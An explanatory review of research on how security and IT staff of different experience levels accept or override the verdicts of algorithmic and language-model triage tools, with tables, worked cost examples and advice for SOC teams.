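Experience should make analysts better at spotting wrong verdicts, because they know more about attacks and harmless activity. It may also make them more confident in their own judgment, so they reject more verdicts, including correct ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how these effects can combine when a tool is right on 90 of 100 alerts.

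| | Wrong verdicts overridden, of 10 | Right verdicts overridden, of 90 | Alerts judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every verdict | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| New analyst | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| Analyst with a few years | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Veteran | 8 | 15 | 83 |

The veteran catches more of the tool's mistakes than anyone else but still gets the fewest alerts right, because they override the tool correctly 8 times and wrongly 15 times.

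### An experiment with IT support staff

In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. They expected skill to grow quickly in the early years and then level off, while reluctance to take an algorithm's advice kept growing. They therefore expected people with moderate experience to gain the most from a tool.

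The staff handle requests from other employees, such as resetting a password or fixing a security problem. The company has more than 7,000 runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for particular problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A machine-learning tool compares the text of a request with past requests and lists the most likely runbooks. After the user picks one and checks details such as the server's address, the tool carries it out. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the participants were not told this.

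Of the 154 volunteers, 153 took part. Most had to resolve four tickets twice, once by hand and once with the tool, with small changes between versions, such as a different user name. The company randomly chose whether the manual tickets or the tool's tickets came first. Participants had four hours.

Overall, they resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the tool's effect varied widely between groups. The table shows its effect on the share of tickets resolved, in percentage points, adjusted for factors such as ticket order.

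| Years in IT | Tickets | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect, first appearances only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 360 | −21 | −29 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | 352 | +16 | −1 (not significant) |
| Over 6, up to 9 | 208 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | 304 | −5 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) |

Only people with three to nine years of experience did significantly better with the tool. The last column excludes tickets that a participant had already seen in the other format, in case practice affected the results. Allen and Choudhury say this check confirms their finding, but it confirms only part of it, because the gain for people with three to six years disappears. The gain for those with six to nine years remains, but it is based on 208 tickets from about 26 people, and the true effect could be from about 5 to 38 points.

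The loss among the least experienced analysts is the more reliable result because it is large in both columns. The veterans gained nothing from the tool, but it didn't clearly hurt them.

Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and people at different job levels received different tickets. The pattern also appeared within the middle job level alone, which makes it less likely that differences in tickets explain it. The company did not measure whether people's reliance would change over weeks of use.

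### Why they rejected good suggestions

Participants rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2% of the tickets they handled with the tool and replaced a wrong one with the right runbook on 3.6%, so they rejected about four correct suggestions for each mistake they corrected. They picked the right runbook 80% of the time, but would have done so 90% of the time by always taking the top suggestion. In about four-fifths of the cases where they rejected a correct suggestion, they picked no runbook and released the ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later.

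Novices seem to have released tickets because they couldn't judge the suggestion. The tickets they released took other novices about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. In interviews, novices said it would be easier to do the job by hand once than to repair the damage if the tool got it wrong. They also didn't know how the tool's accuracy compared with their own.

The tickets that veterans released took their peers no longer than the ones veterans attempted, so difficulty doesn't appear to be why they released them. Veterans said they understood how the company's systems depended on one another, and that a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster" gave them too little information. One with 13 years' experience said that accepting such a suggestion would mean "executing the runbook blindly". Veterans also felt more responsible than junior staff did for what would happen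 if a key server went down.

Allen and Choudhury describe this as aversion, but some of it may have been good judgment. Suppose that doing a ticket by hand costs an extra $25, 10% of the tool's suggestions are wrong, and 5% of wrong fixes take down a server at a cost of $10,000. Accepting a suggestion without checking it then costs an expected $50 (0.1 × 0.05 × $10,000), so working by hand is cheaper if it carries no such risk. The experiment counted only resolved tickets, so choosing to work by hand would have been recorded as a failure.

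The risk argument would be more convincing if veterans had released mainly the risky tickets, but the study doesn't report how risky each ticket was. It also can't show whether they doubted the tool's choice of runbook or its ability to carry the runbook out. Veterans may also have overstated how well they knew the systems, since the average participant had six years of experience in IT but only 2.2 at this company.

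### How far this applies to alert triage

Support staff and first-tier analysts both work through a queue, compare each item with problems they have seen before, and pass hard cases to senior colleagues. In both jobs, a tool that suggests an answer saves time only if people can tell when to accept it. But there are differences that matter for experience:

- A help ticket nearly always reports a real problem, while most alerts are false. The support tool only had to find a remedy.
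- When a fix fails, the user complains again. A SOC analyst may never learn that a closed alert was an attack, so years of triage may build confidence without correcting it.
- Running the wrong runbook changes a live system, which makes it more like disconnecting a server than like opening an alert. Veterans have less reason to be cautious about a suggestion that they investigate something.
- The right runbook resolves about 90% of the company's tickets. First-tier analysts often have only the unwritten knowledge that Kersten and colleagues observed, so two analysts with the same number of years may have learned different things.

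The experiment is therefore good evidence that more experienced people can gain less from a tool, but weak evidence about when in an analyst's career this begins.

### Experts who discounted everyone's advice

Logg and colleagues found a similar reluctance in their experiment with professionals, which compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, whether a country in North America or Europe would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The researchers then gave them advice, attributed to either an algorithm or people, and let them revise their estimates.

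The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and they were less accurate than the online workers when both groups had algorithmic advice. The groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people.

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they ignored the advice, but three forecasts are too few to be sure of that. The researchers used the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for an answer of 50%, and 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on sanctions, which it gave a 12% chance and which came three days before the year ended. Its average of 0.68 was worse than answering 50% to everything, so refusing to follow it was not obviously foolish.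 The source may still have been good in general, since one surprise can decide a comparison of three forecasts.

The weight the professionals gave the advice is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on how the events turned out. But they discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms. If senior analysts behave the same way, they would override a colleague's notes about as often as a tool's verdicts, and a better model would not fix that.

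Participants who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice, regardless of its source. This is a crude measure of familiarity with the technology, and we can infer little from it about analysts who know a particular tool's weaknesses.

### What experience adds in security tasks

*Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) tested people with and without security knowledge on a simplified intrusion detection system. Participants judged individual network events and decided whether a sequence of them was an attack. Those with more knowledge recognized more of the malicious events and mislabeled fewer of the harmless ones. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez distinguish this general knowledge from knowledge of the specific network, which people also need for accurate decisions.

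The result supports the view that experience improves judgment, but it concerns how well people detect attacks themselves, not whether they accept a tool's verdict. It also suggests why a veteran's doubt may be less reliable in a new job. General knowledge helps the veteran recognize that an event could be part of an attack, but only someone who knows the network can say that it happens there every night.

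Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested people with little experience. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to spot phishing emails and 24 people with a computing background to spot intrusions in network data. A few people did both tasks, and none was a professional analyst. Each person judged some items alone and some with an assistant, Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the network data, both now old models.

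| F1 score | Assistant alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The gain was larger on network data, where people did worse alone. Their recall rose from 59% alone to 75% with the assistant. But everyone in that group worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Each person also judged only two samples in each condition. The design can't show whether expertise affected the gain, because the people with more technical training also had the harder task.

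When participants started with a wrong answer and the assistant was right, they switched to its answer in 28 of 42 cases. They also switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one eight times. Switching helped more often than it hurt, but in the phishing task participants weren't very selective about when to switch. The odds that they followed the assistant were nearly five times as high when it phrased its answer definitively. A confident tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, but people who can't check the evidence have little else to go on.

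Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students working alone with 10 who could use any language model. The students with a model did better on most of the easier questions. For example, 88% of them correctly said that one legitimate email was not phishing, compared with 18% of those working alone. On a hard question about which defense suited which threat, several students with a model chose wrongly.

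These figures may be unreliable. Ten people can't score 88%, so some probably didn't answer, and the paper elsewhere gives 64% as the unaided group's lowest score on the emails. Pekaric and colleagues also report that overreliance was worse among people with low scores on a questionnaire about recovering from stress. The questionnaire measures temperament and doesn't distinguish novices from experts.

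### Junior and senior analysts

A trial comparing how junior and senior analysts respond to the same wrong verdicts would answer much of the question of how experience changes reliance. The closest is the trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, in which Bono recorded analysts' years of experience. Analysts with a year or less had recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their normal working day on reported phishing emails.

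If he is right, practice on the particular task mattered more than years in the profession, which fits the distinction between kinds of experience. But the figure measures accuracy, and the paper doesn't break down who followed the agent's wrong verdicts, so we can't tell whether junior analysts relied on the agent too much or senior ones too little.

Field evidence is also weak on this point. Banstola and colleagues told their experienced volunteers to treat the assistant's output as decision support, not as authoritative. The high reuse rate they report may therefore be a poor guide to how a first-month analyst without that briefing would behave.

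### Why the findings conflict

In the threat-report experiment by van Gerwen and colleagues, students with more security expertise agreed with the recommendations more. This contrasts with the common idea in the literature that experts resist algorithms. Roch (2024), for example, cites earlier research to say that experts are more self-confident and more averse to algorithmic advice.

| Study | More experienced people | What the researchers measured | Result |
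| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen and Choudhury | Staff with over nine years in IT | Tickets resolved with the tool and by hand | No gain from the tool |
| Logg and colleagues | National-security professionals | Movement toward advice | Less than lay people |
| van Gerwen and colleagues | Students with more security expertise | Agreement with a recommendation | More than other students |

The samples may explain much of the conflict. Even a master's student with a lot of security expertise probably has less than a professional with ten years in the job. If people get better at recognizing good advice before they become reluctant to take it, the most expert students and the moderately experienced support staff could be at a similar stage.

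The studies also measure reliance differently, and agreement alone doesn't show reliance. If 80% of experts and 50% of novices would reach a sound recommendation without help, the experts will agree with it more often even if they give it no weight. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants for an estimate before showing them the advice.

Allen and Choudhury suggest that the task also matters. Experience should teach people less when they can't easily learn from the results of their decisions, as in forecasting world events, so reluctance would outweigh skill sooner. Triage is probably somewhere between forecasting and support work, since analysts quickly learn whether they were right about some alerts and never learn about others. The three studies differ in sample, measure and task, so it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results. The differences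 in sample and measure would together be enough to produce the conflict, even if experience affected everyone in the same way.

### When people accept too much

The novices in the support experiment rejected too much of the tool's advice, although managers often worry that novices will believe whatever a tool tells them. One possible reason is that rejecting was safe and easy there, because releasing a ticket broke nothing. In triage, accepting a "benign" verdict is often easier than overriding it. A novice who can't judge the verdict may take the easier option in both settings.

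Professional analysts also accept benign verdicts readily. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed far more of the planted malicious emails, as described earlier. But they also correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had called harmless, compared with 65% in the control group. Each queue had 19 of those emails and one planted attack, so deferring to the agent avoided about four false alarms per queue and added about 0.3 missed attacks. If a false alarm costs $25, deferring loses money overall once a missed attack costs more than about $350. A password stolen from an administrator could easily cost more than that.

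Novices probably face a worse trade-off than these analysts, because they are less able to notice the exceptions. Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners worried less about false positives than about missing attacks because they relied too much on language models. A novice who accepts a wrong "benign" verdict on an important machine can do much more damage than one who wastes an hour on a false alarm.

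Working with a tool might also teach novices to judge better. Tariq and colleagues found that people who began with the assistant kept improving when they worked alone, and suggest that the assistant could serve as training. But this improvement was measured on only three emails per person and may have come from ordinary practice, so a SOC shouldn't assume that novices will outgrow overreliance just by using the tool.

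### Whose doubt is better founded

Skepticism is best founded when analysts know both the work and the network, doubt a particular kind of alert, and can say why. The evidence for this is indirect, since no study measured how reliance varies with knowledge of a network. But it fits the finding that security knowledge improves detection, and knowledge of the network is what detectors most often lack.

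Veterans' general distrust is less well supported. They can recognize more of a tool's mistakes, but the most experienced support staff gained nothing from a tool that was right 90% of the time. Veterans' caution is easier to defend when accepting a verdict would disconnect a server, or when the tool doesn't show the reasons for it. A veteran who is new to a company has little justification for closing a "malicious" alert because it looks like harmless activity at their previous company.

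Novices have the least basis for overriding a particular verdict. They may still be right to doubt a tool if nobody has told them how accurate it is, but that doubt should lead them to ask for help. Suppose a novice's investigation stops an attack 60% of the time and a senior analyst's stops it 90% of the time. If the chance of attack is 2% and a check costs $25, the novice's check is worthwhile when the attack would cost more than about $2,100, and the senior analyst's when it would cost more than about $1,400. If the senior analyst's time costs about the same, a novice with an uncertain alert on an important machine should pass it to the senior analyst, whether the tool has called it malicious or benign.

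A SOC can record each analyst's overrides by type of alert and check later which were right. This is a better guide to who overrides well than job titles. If 15 of an analyst's 20 overrides on login alerts were right, luck is an unlikely explanation, because an analyst with a 50% chance of being right on each would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. The same analyst may have a worse record on malware alerts than a junior colleague.
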